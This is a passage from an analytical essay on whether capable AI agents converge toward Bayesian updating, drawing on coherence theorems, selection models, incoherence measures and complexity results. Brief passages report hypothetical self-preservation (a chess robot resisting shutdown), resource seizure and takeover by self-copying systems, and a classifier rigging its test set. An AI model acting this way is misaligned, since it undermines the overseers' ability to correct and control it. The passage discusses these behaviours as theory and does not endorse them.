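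Douven defends the threshold by citing studies in which a threshold model predicted real doctors' decisions well. He also suggests that 0.9 might be the point at which treatment becomes worthwhile once long-term side effects are counted. But the simulation scores doctors only on whether patients survive, so it gives them no credit for holding back because of side effects. A Bayesian doctor who knew how the patients' risks varied and timed treatment to maximise expected survival would do at least as well on average as any of these doctors, since she could copy another doctor's timing if it were better.

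The counterexample does succeed against the narrower claim that an agent should update by Bayes' rule no matter how it makes decisions. Douven's doctors could inherit a better bonus but not a better threshold, so selection improved their survival rates by distorting their credences.

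## The argument that capable agents will move toward Bayesian reasoning

The agent that moves to 0.6 after a red ball loses £0.10 to the bookmaker, but nothing in the example makes it change. It could go on losing £0.10 a round until its money ran out. A proof that departures from Bayes' rule are costly is therefore only the start of an argument that capable agents will come to follow the rule. The full argument seems to need five premises:

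1. An agent that departs from Bayes' rule loses something it wants.
2. This holds for most of the goals an agent might have.
3. Something detects the loss and can change how the agent updates.
4. The change brings the agent closer to Bayes' rule.
5. The agent gains more from the change than the change costs.

Any of these can fail while the others hold. In Douven's simulated hospital, selection detected and corrected losses, but by replacing Bayesian doctors with biased ones. A repair can also cost too much. When ticket prices vary at random, a credence of 0.6 costs the urn agent an average of £0.02 each time it sees a red ball, so a £10 repair pays for itself only after 500 red balls.

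Even if all five premises are true of an agent, they imply only that it will improve. The convergence claim follows only if greater capability also makes the losses larger, or makes them easier to find or fix.

### How the argument developed

Later writers usually trace the argument to the computer scientist Steve Omohundro. In *Transcript of Singularity Summit Talk*, Omohundro (2007) began with a weakness in older defences of rational choice. John von Neumann and his successors had derived expected-utility maximisation from axioms, but an AI that developed in some complicated way might not obey their axioms. Omohundro therefore asked what the AI would lose by breaking them.

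Omohundro calls anything that uses up an agent's resources without benefiting it, by its own standards, a vulnerability. Suppose an agent would rather be in San Francisco than in Palo Alto, in Berkeley than in San Francisco, and in Palo Alto than in Berkeley. It will drive in circles, using time and fuel without ending up better off. Dutch books are vulnerabilities in an agent's beliefs. Omohundro argued that a system able to improve itself will remove its vulnerabilities, and that all such systems will therefore end up in the same small class of rational agents, whether they started as neural networks or theorem provers. The abstract of *The Nature of Self-Improving Artificial Intelligence* (2007), the paper behind the talk, makes the same claim.

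Omohundro explicitly invokes Bayes' rule in *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a talk he gave in March 2008. He says that an agent must act as if it maximised expected utility and updated its credences by Bayes' rule, or it can lose resources for nothing. He adds that a self-improving AI will want to remove all its irrationalities "if it is not too expensive in terms of resources", a condition that summaries of his view tend to omit. The accompanying paper, Omohundro (2008), is better known for its chess-playing robot, which resists being turned off because it can't win games while off.

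In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which Gallow examines in *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom listed five things that would help agents with a wide range of goals. One is cognitive enhancement, which would include better updating but also a bigger memory, so Bostrom's claim isn't specific to Bayes' rule. Yudkowsky stayed closer to Omohundro, arguing in his 2017 essay "Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities" that an agent that never throws away something it wants must choose as if it had consistent probabilities and utilities.

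In *Let's talk about "Convergent Rationality"* (2019), the machine-learning researcher David Krueger questioned what he called the convergent rationality thesis, that AI systems become more rational as they become more intelligent. By "rational" he means roughly that a system chooses its actions for their consequences, which requires more than having Bayesian beliefs. Krueger thinks Omohundro's argument assumes an AI that is already fairly rational, and he doubts that every learning system will become that rational. He also thinks people who disagree about AI risk often disagree about this thesis without noticing.

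In July 2026, AIXI Labs made the more specific claim that long-horizon agents converge toward some version of AIXI. The announcement lists questions that a rigorous version of the claim would have to answer, such as how to model an agent that reasons about itself while it improves, and how limits on computation and model size affect the preference for simple hypotheses. Another is whether some limit-computable predictor is better than Solomonoff's. If so, capable agents might converge toward that predictor instead.

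### What could do the correcting

The argument works only if something can find a bad update rule and replace it. Its defenders have suggested that this could be the agent itself, the training process that produces the agent, or competition between agents.

An agent that rewrites its own code could go furthest, according to Omohundro, because it can look for weaknesses that nobody has exploited yet. But it has to understand how it works, predict what a change will do, and have goals definite enough to judge the result. It also has to judge the change by its own current credences, which limits what it will repair. Before the draw, the urn agent expects less squared error from Bayes' rule than from its own plan, so it has a reason to switch. Once it has seen a red ball and moved to 0.6, it no longer thinks that 0.8 would be an improvement:

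$$\text{stay at } 0.6:\quad 0.6 \times 0.4^2 + 0.4 \times 0.6^2 = 0.24$$

$$\text{move to } 0.8:\quad 0.6 \times 0.2^2 + 0.4 \times 0.8^2 = 0.28$$

The agent will adopt Bayes' rule for later draws and keep the mistaken 0.6 as its starting point, unless it has some reason to trust its old credences over its new credence.

Krueger suspects that self-improvement has more general limits. He compares it to counting, where repeatedly adding one never takes you beyond the finite numbers. An agent might improve indefinitely within one way of reasoning and never see a reason to adopt a better one. A commenter on his post gives the example of an agent that cares only about the next hour. If it builds a successor, the successor will care only about the hour after its own creation, even long after that hour has passed.

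Training requires much less of the agent. An outside process measures the agent's errors and adjusts it, so the agent doesn't have to understand itself or want anything. This can work only if the errors show up in the training data and the agent can represent a better rule. Training also moves the agent's credences toward the frequencies in the data, which may not match its initial credences. If the mostly red urn came up in 3 of every 11 training rounds, the best credence after a red ball would be 0.6, and training would lower an agent's credence from 0.8 toward that value.

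Training may make a system's predictions more accurate without making it care about accuracy. Krueger points out that an image classifier could get a perfect score by altering the test set to contain only one kind of image. A system that wanted a high score would prefer to do this if it could, but in his experience classifiers trained in the usual way don't try to. A strong version of his thesis predicts that they would start trying with enough capacity and pressure.

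On the other hand, training can get around a limitation that designers thought they had built in. A commenter on Krueger's post recalls a simulated robot from OpenAI whose neural network had no memory. OpenAI believed that in some cases the robot stored information in the position of its arms. So a trained system may be able to use something its network can't represent internally.

Competition selects among agents that differ in how they update. In a market, traders look for irrational bets and take the other side, so the people who make such bets lose money and either learn or drop out. In nature, animals that waste effort leave fewer offspring. Omohundro accepts that both kinds of competition correct only the mistakes that arise. He describes a bird that mistook its reflection in the shiny bumper of his family's car for a rival and flew at it for hours every day for a month. Evolution would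 have removed this behaviour if the bird's ancestors had lived among such bumpers.

An AI system on the market is in a similar position. Customers may abandon a system that forecasts next week's sales badly, but its maker loses nothing if its forecasts are bad for situations that have never come up.

### Populations that update without thinking

Natural selection is related to Bayes' rule in a more direct way. Suppose half of a population belongs to one type and half to another, and the first type leaves four surviving offspring for every one that the second leaves. In the next generation the first type makes up 80% of the population. The calculation is the same as for the red ball, where the evidence was four times as probable under one hypothesis as under the other:

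$$\text{new share} = \frac{\text{old share} \times \text{fitness}}{\text{average fitness}}$$

A type's old share of the population corresponds to a prior, its fitness to a likelihood, and its new share to a posterior. The population changes as a Bayesian's credences would, although its individual members may never update on anything.

This correspondence doesn't guarantee that the population learns anything useful, as Ebtekar and colleagues illustrate with imaginary creatures. Each creature is born with a fixed rule that turns any whole number from 0 to 18 into a number in the same range. All the creatures face the same test number each day, and only those whose rule returns it unchanged survive. After tests with 4, 8 and 11, every survivor's rule returns those three numbers unchanged. But if the first generation contained every possible rule in equal numbers, only one survivor in nineteen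 passes the next test with a new number, which is no better than chance. More survivors pass if simple rules, such as "return whatever you receive", were more common in the first generation. Ebtekar and colleagues think this was true of early life, because molecules form simple circuits more readily than complicated ones.

These creatures can't respond to evidence, so the example doesn't show whether selection would favour individuals that do. Lo and Zhang (2021) built a model to answer that in *The evolutionary origin of Bayesian heuristics and finite memory*. Each individual lives for one period, makes one choice, has offspring and dies. It chooses by a rule that sets the probability of each choice given past conditions, and its offspring inherit the rule unchanged.

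In their running example, individuals choose whether to build a shelter by the river or on the plateau. All individuals face the same weather. If it is sunny, those by the river have offspring and those on the plateau have none. If it rains, the reverse happens. Suppose it is sunny in 80% of periods and a well-placed individual has three offspring.

| Probability of building by the river | Average offspring per individual | Long-run growth per generation |
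|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.50 | × 1.50 |
| 0.8 | 2.04 | × 1.82 |
| 0.9 | 2.22 | × 1.74 |
| 1.0 | 2.40 | extinct at the first rain |

Always building by the river maximises an individual's expected number of offspring, but a type that always does so dies out in the first rainy period. The type that grows fastest builds there 80% of the time, matching the probability of sun. If past conditions reveal something about the coming weather, the fastest-growing type matches the posterior probability of sun given those conditions. For example, a clue that should raise a Bayesian's probability of sun from 50% to 80% raises the share of this type's shelters built by the river from 50% to 80%.

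Lo and Zhang say that this only resembles Bayesian inference, because the individuals are mindless and have no representation of probability. The winning behaviour also depends only on what affects reproduction, so it need not reflect the true probabilities of anything else. If two kinds of weather led to the same numbers of offspring, selection would never lead the population to distinguish them.

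The outcome also depends on how risk is shared. Lo and Zhang cite work by the philosopher Samir Okasha in which each individual's luck is independent of the others'. In that case, selection favours the choice with the highest expected number of offspring, so everyone should build by the river when sun is more likely than rain. Selection favours using the evidence in both models, but the same posterior leads to different decisions.

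The model supports a fairly limited form of convergence. It shows that competition can produce Bayesian-looking responses in creatures that can't reason, if the right behaviour exists somewhere in the population and mistakes affect survival. Competition also favours limited memory in some environments, including ones that keep changing. This is sometimes consistent with the Bayesian ideal, because a Bayesian who knew that the weather depended only on last year's conditions would also ignore older records.

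### Whether an incoherent agent has to lose anything

Omohundro and Yudkowsky rely on coherence theorems, which connect consistent preferences with maximising expected utility. In the best known of these, von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that an agent whose preferences satisfy certain axioms chooses as if it maximised the expected value of some utility function.

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, made an influential objection to the use of this theorem, and in a comment on Krueger's post he calls the theorem "vacuous" as a reason to expect rational AI. Any behaviour maximises some utility function if the function can depend on everything that happens. The driver who circles between Palo Alto, San Francisco and Berkeley may like that route. We can call the trip a waste only if we know that the driver wanted to end up somewhere. Similarly, the urn agent's certain loss of £0.10 is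 bad for the agent only if it wants money and doesn't care how the money is lost.

Krueger agrees that the theorem has this problem, but replies that in practice we can often recognise what an agent is trying to do and where its reasoning goes wrong. That seems right for a chess program that keeps losing its queen. The objection is also weaker when applied to training, because the designers decide what counts as an error, whether or not the system has goals of its own. It is most serious for self-modification, where only the agent's own preferences can give it a reason to change.

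The philosopher Elliott Thornley raised a different difficulty in his 2023 essay "There are no coherence theorems". He pointed out that the theorems people cite describe agents that satisfy the axioms, but don't prove that agents that violate them must lose anything. He focused on completeness, the axiom that, given any two options, an agent must either prefer one or be exactly indifferent between them.

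Suppose an agent can't rank a holiday in Rome against one in Oslo, and still can't when someone adds £10 to the Rome holiday. It starts with Rome plus £10, swaps it for Oslo, and then swaps Oslo for Rome without the £10. It now has an option it considers strictly worse than the one it started with, which is how a money pump works. Thornley's agent avoids this by never accepting an option worse than one it has already given up. Having given up Rome plus £10, it refuses Rome alone. This policy protects it from money pumps even though its preferences remain incomplete.

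This argument is about preferences, but a similar one applies to credences. An agent might have a range of credences in H, from 0.6 to 0.8, instead of a single number. If a ticket pays £1 when H is true, the agent could buy below £0.60, sell above £0.80 and refuse every trade in between. A bookmaker who offered it a set of bets at one time couldn't guarantee a profit. So even if exploitation pushes agents toward consistency, it may not push them to the precise credences of the textbook ideal. An agent with a range does turn down some bets that a well-informed Bayesian would accept, but it can't be sure in advance which ones.

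Shah still expects people to build advanced AI systems that pursue goals, because people want help with their own goals and designers know how to build such systems. This expectation doesn't depend on any theorem about exploitation. He mentions Google Maps as an example of a useful program that doesn't pursue goals.

### Desires drawn at random

Bayes' rule is useful for making money, winning at chess and curing diseases, but the argument requires it to be useful for most goals. The philosopher Gallow tests a similar claim about the items on Bostrom's list. He imagines a superintelligent agent, Sia, and assumes we know nothing about what she wants. She assigns a value to every complete way the world could go, and Gallow treats these values as independent random draws with the same average.

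Gallow proves that for any two acts in a one-off decision, Sia is as likely to prefer the first as the second, because every desire that favours the outcome of one act has an equally likely counterpart that favours the outcome of the other. So if she has to choose between improving her own reasoning and leaving it alone, we should put the odds at even.

With more options, some small biases appear. Sia is more likely to choose acts whose results she can predict, to keep her desires as they are, and to choose acts that give her more choices later. The last bias can be large in simple cases. Suppose upgrading her reasoning would give Sia nine possible plans and declining would leave her with one, and that all ten are equally predictable. Each of the nine has an even chance of being better than the plan without the upgrade, but there is a 0.9 probability that the best of the ten is one of the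 nine. Gallow doubts that this makes Sia much more likely to choose cognitive enhancement, because she can't easily predict what she would choose after an upgrade, and her bias toward predictable acts would count against it.

He also distinguishes what would be valuable to have from what is rational to pursue. Being a billionaire would help most people reach their goals, but most people sensibly don't try to become one, because trying would take too much time and probably fail. If Sia's only goal is to bring you a quart of milk from the shop as soon as possible, stopping to improve her mind would make you wait longer.

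Good's theorem about the value of free evidence holds for any utility function. Gallow's result seems to conflict with it because the two make different assumptions about what an agent can care about. Good's agent cares about the outcome of its bet, not the reasoning that led to it. Sia's desires cover the whole history of the world, including what happens in her own head, so she is as likely as not to prefer, for its own sake, a history in which she moves to 0.6.

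For goals that concern only the outside world, the premise therefore holds in a modest form, because an agent that departs from Bayes' rule can expect to do worse in at least some decisions. Whether most goals are like this depends on where AI systems get them. Gallow draws goals at random, with the value of each possible history independent of the others, so Sia might love one world and hate another that differs by a single atom. Training is unlikely to produce desires like that, because it rewards systems for the same sort of result in many slightly different situations.

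### The price of getting closer

An agent may know that it is losing something and still have no reason to change. *AI prediction case study 5*, which assesses Omohundro's 2008 paper, objects that the expected utility theorem shows only that certain agents can be exploited. It adds that this doesn't directly imply that an AI will be driven to become rational, and that Omohundro's paper gives no real evidence for assuming that it will. The closest approximation to Bayes' rule that an agent can compute may also leave it exploitable in ways that no one will discover.

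Omohundro's theory implies that a self-improving agent would stop short of ideal Bayesian reasoning. Under his resource balance principle, an efficient agent divides its resources so that a small increase would help equally in every part of the system. If extra memory would help more than extra time spent on updating, the agent should add memory instead.

Suppose imperfect updating costs an agent £8, and each extra hour of computing halves the remaining loss. If an hour costs £0.75, the agent should buy three hours and accept the last £1 of loss, because a fourth hour would save only £0.50. If the price falls to £0.10, it should buy six hours and accept a loss of about £0.13. Cheaper computing brings the agent closer to Bayes' rule, as the convergence claim predicts, but some loss remains at any positive price.

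In the example, the problem stays the same while computing gets cheaper. In practice, people tend to give more capable systems harder problems, and the number of possibilities a Bayesian has to consider can grow much faster than the available computing power. A system that updates almost perfectly on a problem about two urns may still be far from the Bayesian ideal when it advises a government.

Omohundro also applies his principle to memory. He says the only purpose of a memory is to help with later decisions, so an efficient agent keeps full details of a meeting with a tiger, compresses less important experiences, and forgets some altogether. An idealised Bayesian agent never needs to forget anything. An agent that followed Omohundro's advice perfectly would use its resources rationally, but its credences would sometimes differ from those of a Bayesian that had seen the same evidence and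 remembered all of it.

### A sequence on paper and the systems companies build

As the commenter on AIXI Labs' announcement objected, defining a series of algorithms that converges to AIXI would not show that the systems companies train are converging to it too. A theorist could define such a series by having each algorithm spend longer than the last estimating AIXI's formula, but theorists can define a series that converges to almost anything. For example, a series of ever larger lookup tables converges to Ngo's Blockhead, and nobody expects AI companies to build such tables.

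The commenter also says he would change his mind if someone could describe a series of agents that starts with today's training methods and ends with an agent that behaves like AIXI. Each agent would have to be better than the last at working out what people want, until one ignored what its designers meant by its rewards.

In the same discussion, AIXI Labs described language models as the best approximation to AIXI known so far, and said that it wants to understand these systems, not make them more like AIXI. The comparison is easiest to defend for the predictive half of AIXI, since companies train language models to predict text. It is much harder to defend for the other half, which chooses actions to maximise reward over a long future. A system could come close to Solomonoff's predictor in its forecasts without ever coming to maximise reward as AIXI does.

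In a comment on Krueger's post, Demski argues that people shouldn't rely on convergence failing either. Even if image classifiers never turn into agents, someone could use the same technology to build a system that pursues goals, or ask a powerful imitator to imitate an agent. He thinks a safety plan should depend on AI staying irrational only if there are quite strong arguments that it will. His argument doesn't establish how likely convergence is.

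### Convergence of beliefs and convergence of goals

Omohundro used the same theory to argue that AI systems would become rational and that they would try to preserve themselves and gather resources. The second idea, usually called instrumental convergence, is about what agents try to get, while Bayesian convergence is about how they respond to evidence. The two ideas are easy to confuse because AIXI combines Bayesian updating with a reason to seek control of its reward.

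Agents could converge on goals without converging on Bayesian beliefs. *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) describes a universe divided into regions and an agent that wants some of them to end up in particular states. Resources such as energy give the agent more actions to choose from. In this model, the agent will generally take resources even from a region it doesn't care about, as long as it recovers the resources it uses to take them, as a solar panel recovers the energy used to make it. The agent has no reason to leave people in that region alone.

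The model assumes that the agent picks the best strategy available and knows exactly what each action will do, so the agent never receives evidence and has no credences to revise. To resist being turned off, Omohundro's chess robot only has to understand that it wins no games while it is off, and it could understand that while making large errors about everything else.

Agents could also converge on Bayesian beliefs without converging on goals. LawZero's proposed predictor would have no goals, and the goal of BoMAI, the agent in the sealed room, gives it no reason to seek power outside. Both designs depend on making a system's beliefs more accurate without expanding its goals, and evidence that training improves predictions doesn't show whether the designs will work.

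Different facts would support the two kinds of convergence. Researchers can test whether beliefs converge by giving systems of increasing ability the same evidence and comparing their forecasts with the correct posterior. Whether agents converge on acquiring resources depends on their environment, including how easily they can obtain resources and whether anyone would resist. Krueger adds that a system might not need good reasoning to be dangerous, because something that copied itself fast enough could take over the Earth's resources even if it had no model of the world.

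## Whether a partial step toward the ideal is an improvement

The argument for convergence assumes that an agent gains whenever it moves closer to Bayes' rule. This is a safe assumption about an agent with only one fault. If an agent has two faults that cancel each other out, correcting only one may make it do worse.

### Two errors that cancel

In a variant of the two-urn example, only one draw in five comes from the mostly red urn, so the odds on H before the draw are 1 to 4. A red ball is four times as probable if H is true as if H is false, so drawing one raises the odds to 1 to 1, and the correct credence in H is then 0.5.

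An agent that ignores both the base rate and the ball starts at 0.5 and stays there, which happens to be the correct probability after a red ball. If someone corrects its updating but not its prior, it moves to 0.8 after a red ball and becomes far too confident. Its expected squared error in that case, calculated from the true frequencies, rises from 0.25 to 0.34.

The agent still sees the change as an improvement. Its prior gives H a probability of 0.8 after a red ball, so it expects the change to cut its squared error from 0.25 to 0.16. Only a comparison with actual outcomes, such as training provides, could reveal that the prior is wrong.

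This example is less damaging to Bayes' rule than it looks, because the agent will also see blue balls. After a blue ball, the correct credence in H is about 0.06. The corrected agent moves to 0.2, while the original agent stays at 0.5.

| | Share of draws | Expected error if the agent ignores the ball | Expected error if it updates from 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red ball | 32% | 0.25 | 0.34 |
| Blue ball | 68% | 0.25 | 0.08 |
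| All draws | 100% | 0.25 | 0.16 |

So the correction makes the agent worse after a red ball but better on average. The average would be 0.16 whatever the base rate, because 80% of the balls drawn from either urn match that urn's main colour.

Other errors cancel every time. Suppose that a fair coin chooses the urn and the agent hears about the ball from two reporters, one of whom copies the other. The agent mistakenly treats the reports as independent, but it also gives each report too little weight, multiplying or dividing the odds by 2 instead of 4. Two reports of a red ball multiply the odds by 4 in total, which takes the agent to the correct credence of 0.8, and two reports of a blue ball take it to 0.2, which is also correct.

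If someone corrects only the weight of each report, the agent shifts its odds by a factor of 16, which moves its probability to 0.94 after red or 0.06 after blue. Its expected squared error rises from 0.16 to 0.18 in either case. The agent would approve of this change too, because it believes it has two independent reports.

### The theory of the second best

The economists Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster studied a general version of this problem. In 1956 they proved that when one condition for an optimum can't be met, meeting the others may no longer be the best policy. For example, a monopoly that pollutes a river restricts its output to keep prices high, which also limits the pollution. If the government breaks up the monopoly but can't control pollution, people may end up worse off.

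Daoust (2024), in *What Second-Best Epistemology Could Be*, asks whether the theorem applies to Bayesian reasoning. The theorem requires a goal that depends on at least three continuous quantities, a constraint on the values they can take together, and some interaction between them, such as cancelling each other or being useful only in combination. The usual Bayesian rules don't fit this description well, because an agent either obeys them or doesn't, and the textbook agent has no constraints. Daoust therefore applies the theorem to a theory in which agents can be more or less rational.

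In Daoust's example, Anna has credences in A, B and not-B. Her credences in B and not-B should add up to 1. She also knows that A and B are independent and that there is a 0.5 chance that both are true, so her credences in A and B should multiply to 0.5. Daoust limits the combinations of credences she can hold, but she can meet both requirements with credences of about 0.77, 0.65 and 0.35. He then adds another constraint that rules this solution out. The best credences still open to her are about 0.89, 0.70 and 0.24, which violate an optimality condition that she could still have satisfied.

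This proves that second-best problems can arise for Bayesian agents, but not that they are common. Daoust chose the constraints to make the mathematics work, and nothing suggests that real reasoners face them. His more useful point is that "approximating an ideal" can mean getting closer to the ideal values or getting more of what makes them worth having. A walker who wants to be as high as possible but can't reach the highest summit may end up higher by climbing a nearby hill than by walking down into the valley on the way to the summit.

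### Julia Staffel's degrees of incoherence

The philosopher Julia Staffel has worked out in detail when partial steps toward the ideal help. Staffel (2015), *Measuring the overall incoherence of credence functions*, compares several measures of how incoherent an agent is. Some are based on how much a bookmaker could be sure of winning from the agent, relative to the stakes, and others on the distance from the agent's credences to the nearest coherent ones. She favours one measure of each kind. In her book *Unsettled Thoughts*, she argues that less irrational credences are generally more accurate and better at guiding action.

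Suppose an agent has a credence of 0.2 that a coin will land heads and 0.2 that it will land tails. The nearest coherent credences are 0.5 and 0.5. The table shows what happens as the agent moves directly toward them.

| Credence in heads and in tails | Squared error, however the coin lands | Sure loss per £1 of stakes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 and 0.2 | 0.68 | £0.30 |
| 0.3 and 0.3 | 0.58 | £0.20 |
| 0.4 and 0.4 | 0.52 | £0.10 |
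| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.50 | £0 |

De Bona and Staffel prove in *Graded Incoherence for Accuracy-Firsters* that certain ways of becoming less incoherent always improve accuracy. For a wide class of measures, moving directly toward the nearest coherent credences is one of these ways. The two later proved that an agent can always approximate coherence in a way that both improves its accuracy and makes it less vulnerable to Dutch books.

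The guarantee doesn't cover every way of becoming less incoherent. If the agent moved from credences of 0.2 in heads and 0.2 in tails to 0.1 in heads and 0.9 in tails, it would be coherent, but its squared error if the coin landed heads would rise from 0.68 to 1.62. The degree of incoherence measures only how much accuracy the agent could be sure of gaining by moving to the nearest coherent credences. In the example, the squared distance from the agent's original credences to the nearest coherent ones, 0.5 and 0.5, is 0.18, which is also how much its squared error would fall, from 0.68 to 0.50, however the coin landed. A more incoherent agent may therefore be closer to the truth than a less incoherent one.

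Even a step that is guaranteed to improve accuracy can lead to worse decisions. Konek, in *Degrees of Incoherence, Dutch Bookability & Guidance Value*, supposes that the agent knows the coin lands heads only 20% of the time. It has to choose between two gambles:

| | Heads | Tails | Expected value, given the known chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe gamble | 3 | 4 | 3.8 |
| Risky gamble | −1 | 6 | 4.6 |

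If the agent uses its credence of 0.2 in heads to decide, it rightly chooses the risky gamble. As its credences move toward 0.5 and 0.5, its credence in heads passes one third and it switches to the safe gamble. Its credences have become more accurate overall, but its choice is worse.

The agent's credence in heads was correct from the start, but its credence in tails was too low. Raising only the second to 0.8 would have given an expected squared error of 0.32 instead of 0.50. This improvement isn't guaranteed, because the coin could still land heads, but an agent that knows the chances has good reason to prefer it. Konek concludes that sure losses are a poor measure of how well credences guide action. He would keep Staffel's strategy but score credences by the decisions based on them. He proves that some route toward coherence then guarantees gains in both accuracy and guidance, if the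 two measures are similar enough.

Learning raises another problem because, as De Bona and Staffel point out in *Updating Incoherent Credences* (2021), conditionalisation isn't defined for an agent whose credences are incoherent. They extend the Dutch book argument to find a property that such an agent's updating plan should have. In *Approximate Coherentism and Luck*, Babic considers agents whose credences add up to the wrong total. He has them multiply their credences by the likelihoods but not rescale the results, since rescaling would erase the incoherence he wants to study. He finds that whether the less coherent of two agents becomes the more coherent one can depend on how a coin lands. He concludes that an agent's degree of incoherence is a poor guide to how rational it is, because it can depend on luck. But the usual form of Bayes' rule requires rescaling, which would make these agents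 coherent immediately.

*Accuracy and Coherence*, a summary published by the British Society for the Philosophy of Science, argues that beyond some point, changing how we reason to make our judgements more accurate often makes them less coherent. Suppose a forecaster uses one method to estimate the probability of rain on Saturday and another to estimate the probability of rain at some point over the weekend. The best available estimates are 0.58 and 0.62, but the two methods give 0.60 and 0.55. These forecasts are incoherent, because rain on Saturday cannot be more likely than rain at some point over the weekend. Forecasting 0.5 for both would be coherent, but each forecast would be further from the best estimate. Checking the two methods against each other would improve the incoherent forecasts. This is easy with two forecasts, but with thousands of related ones it may take more computation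 than the forecaster has.

### How hard Bayesian inference is

Computer scientists have studied how much computation this reasoning takes in Bayesian networks, which represent a set of uncertain facts and specify which of them depend directly on which others. A medical network might connect diseases to the symptoms they cause. The network can be far smaller than a table listing the probability of every combination of facts, but an agent using it still has to calculate the probability of a disease given the symptoms.

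In 1990 Gregory Cooper proved that computing exact probabilities in a Bayesian network is NP-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as any problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly. One such problem is deciding whether any assignment of true and false to the variables in a logical formula makes the formula true. We can turn this into a question about a Bayesian network by letting a fair coin determine each variable and adding nodes that compute whether the formula is true. The formula then has a probability above zero of being true only if some assignment makes it true. Most computer scientists believe that no algorithm can efficiently solve every case of an NP-hard problem.

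Approximating the answer is also hard. In 1993 Paul Dagum and Michael Luby proved that estimating a conditional probability in a Bayesian network is NP-hard, even with any fixed error allowance below 0.5. An algorithm that always answers 0.5 is never off by more than 0.5, so no efficient algorithm can guarantee a smaller maximum error on every network unless every NP problem has an efficient solution.

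The logical formula also helps explain this result. Suppose an efficient algorithm could estimate, with an error below 0.5, the probability that the first variable is true given that the whole formula is true. If the estimate is 0.5 or more, the real probability must be above zero, so some solution makes the first variable true. If the estimate is below 0.5, the real probability must be below 1, so some solution makes it false. We could fix the first variable accordingly and repeat this for each remaining variable until we had a complete solution.

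These are worst-case results, so the problems an agent actually meets may be easier. For example, exact inference is fast if at most one path connects each pair of facts in a network. Dagum and Luby later found an efficient way to approximate probabilities in networks with no conditional probabilities close to zero. When there is no evidence to take into account, about 20,000 simulated cases are enough to estimate a probability to within 0.01, with 95% confidence. But if only one case in a billion matches what the agent saw, a simple simulation needs about a billion cases to produce one it can use.

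The results also don't favour any rival to Bayes' rule, because a different method that always gave the right probabilities would be solving the same problem and would face the same difficulty. If NP-hard problems can't be solved efficiently, as is usually believed, the results rule out an efficient agent that gets close to the correct posterior in every problem it could be given. Any real agent must then do badly on some problems or take a very long time over them, so we need a standard for judging which compromises are good.

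### Standards for agents with limited computation

In 1971 I. J. Good, who proved the theorem about free evidence, used the term "type II rationality" for maximising expected utility after allowing for the time and effort of the calculation. An agent that meets this standard stops calculating when it expects the benefit of further thought to be too small to justify the time and effort. Bayesian reasoning is part of the standard, since the agent still needs credences and expected values, including some about its own thinking. But working out whether to think further also takes thought, so at some point the agent has to rely on a rule it hasn't evaluated.

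Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian avoided this regress in 1995 by evaluating programs instead of individual decisions. They call a program bounded-optimal if it has the highest expected utility, in a given set of environments, of all the programs a particular machine can run. A program can be bounded-optimal without doing any Bayesian calculation. For example, an agent that only ever bets at even odds on the urn with the fair coin can follow the rule "accept after red, decline after blue" without ever having a credence.

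Bounded optimality also deals with cancelling errors. If a machine is too simple to detect that one reporter is copying the other, the best program for it may well give each report half its proper weight. Nobody has to decide whether that program is close to Bayes' rule. But finding the best program can be extremely hard, so Russell and Subramanian also defined a weaker standard, which a program meets if, on a machine faster by some constant factor, it would do as well as the best program does on the original machine. The designer still needs probabilities for the environments to compare programs, and so still uses Bayesian ideas even if the agent doesn't.

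*A Unified Framework for Resource-Bounded Autonomous Agents Interacting with Unknown Environments* (Ortega, 2010) develops another standard. Ortega had been disappointed that scaled-down versions of AIXI either worked only in narrow domains or couldn't handle more than toy problems, whereas ants and bees find food in complex terrain with very limited resources. His theory measures resources in units of information and subtracts a penalty for using them from expected utility. Classical rationality is the limiting case in which the penalty is zero.

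In a similar approach, called "resource rationality", psychologists work out how a mind could best use limited computation and compare the result with what people do. The target doesn't have to be the Bayesian posterior. If an agent only needs to make good decisions, a few rough samples may be enough. But many resource-rational models do assume that the mind is trying to get as close to the posterior as its limited computation allows.

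### A model that charges for changing one's mind

Zhu, Sanborn and colleagues (2023), in *Computation-Limited Bayesian Updating*, present a model of this kind. The agent wants its new credences $q$ to be close to the Bayesian posterior, but it pays a price $\lambda$ for each unit of distance it moves from its prior. It chooses the $q$ that minimises

$$D(q \,\|\, \text{posterior}) + \lambda\,D(q \,\|\, \text{prior})$$

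where $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one set of probabilities differs from another. The solution looks like Bayes' rule with the evidence toned down:

$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times (\text{likelihood ratio})^{1/(1+\lambda)}$$

If there is no penalty for changing its belief, $\lambda$ is 0 and the agent follows Bayes' rule. With $\lambda$ at 1, the agent gives the evidence half its proper weight, so a red ball doubles the odds and raises its probability from 0.5 to about 0.67. With $\lambda$ at 3, the probability rises only to about 0.59. The model therefore predicts that people will underweight new evidence but give their prior its full weight.

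Psychologists have tested people on problems much like the two urns since the 1960s. Zhu and colleagues used results that the economist Daniel Benjamin collected in 2019 to estimate how much weight people gave to the evidence and to their prior. A perfect Bayesian would give each a weight of 1.

| | Weight on evidence | Weight on prior |
|---|---|---|
| Estimates reported in earlier papers | 0.47 | 0.90 |
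| New analysis of 127 observations from four papers | 0.33 | 0.95 |

At a weight of 0.47, someone who starts at 0.5 and sees a red ball moves to about 0.66 instead of 0.8. The prediction about evidence does well, but the one about priors is only roughly right, since the 95% confidence interval for the earlier papers is 0.88 to 0.91, which excludes 1. The model also reproduces the finding that people underweight evidence more when it is more informative.

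The model predicts that people will reason more like Bayesians if computation takes less effort. Zhu and colleagues compare this prediction with studies in which older children gave the Bayesian answer more often than younger ones, and adults more often still. But they assumed, without measuring it, that computation takes steadily less effort with age, so the comparison is fairly weak evidence for the model. People may also underweight evidence because they misjudge the likelihoods, have trouble combining several pieces of information, or reasonably doubt what the experimenter told them about the urns.

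The model's measure of computational effort is also questionable, because it penalises the agent for how far its credences move. An agent needs only a little arithmetic to work out that a red ball should raise its credence from 0.5 to 0.8, but it could spend hours on a large Bayesian network and find that its credence should hardly change. Zhu and colleagues argue that the model should still describe any approximation method in which more computation produces a larger change in belief.

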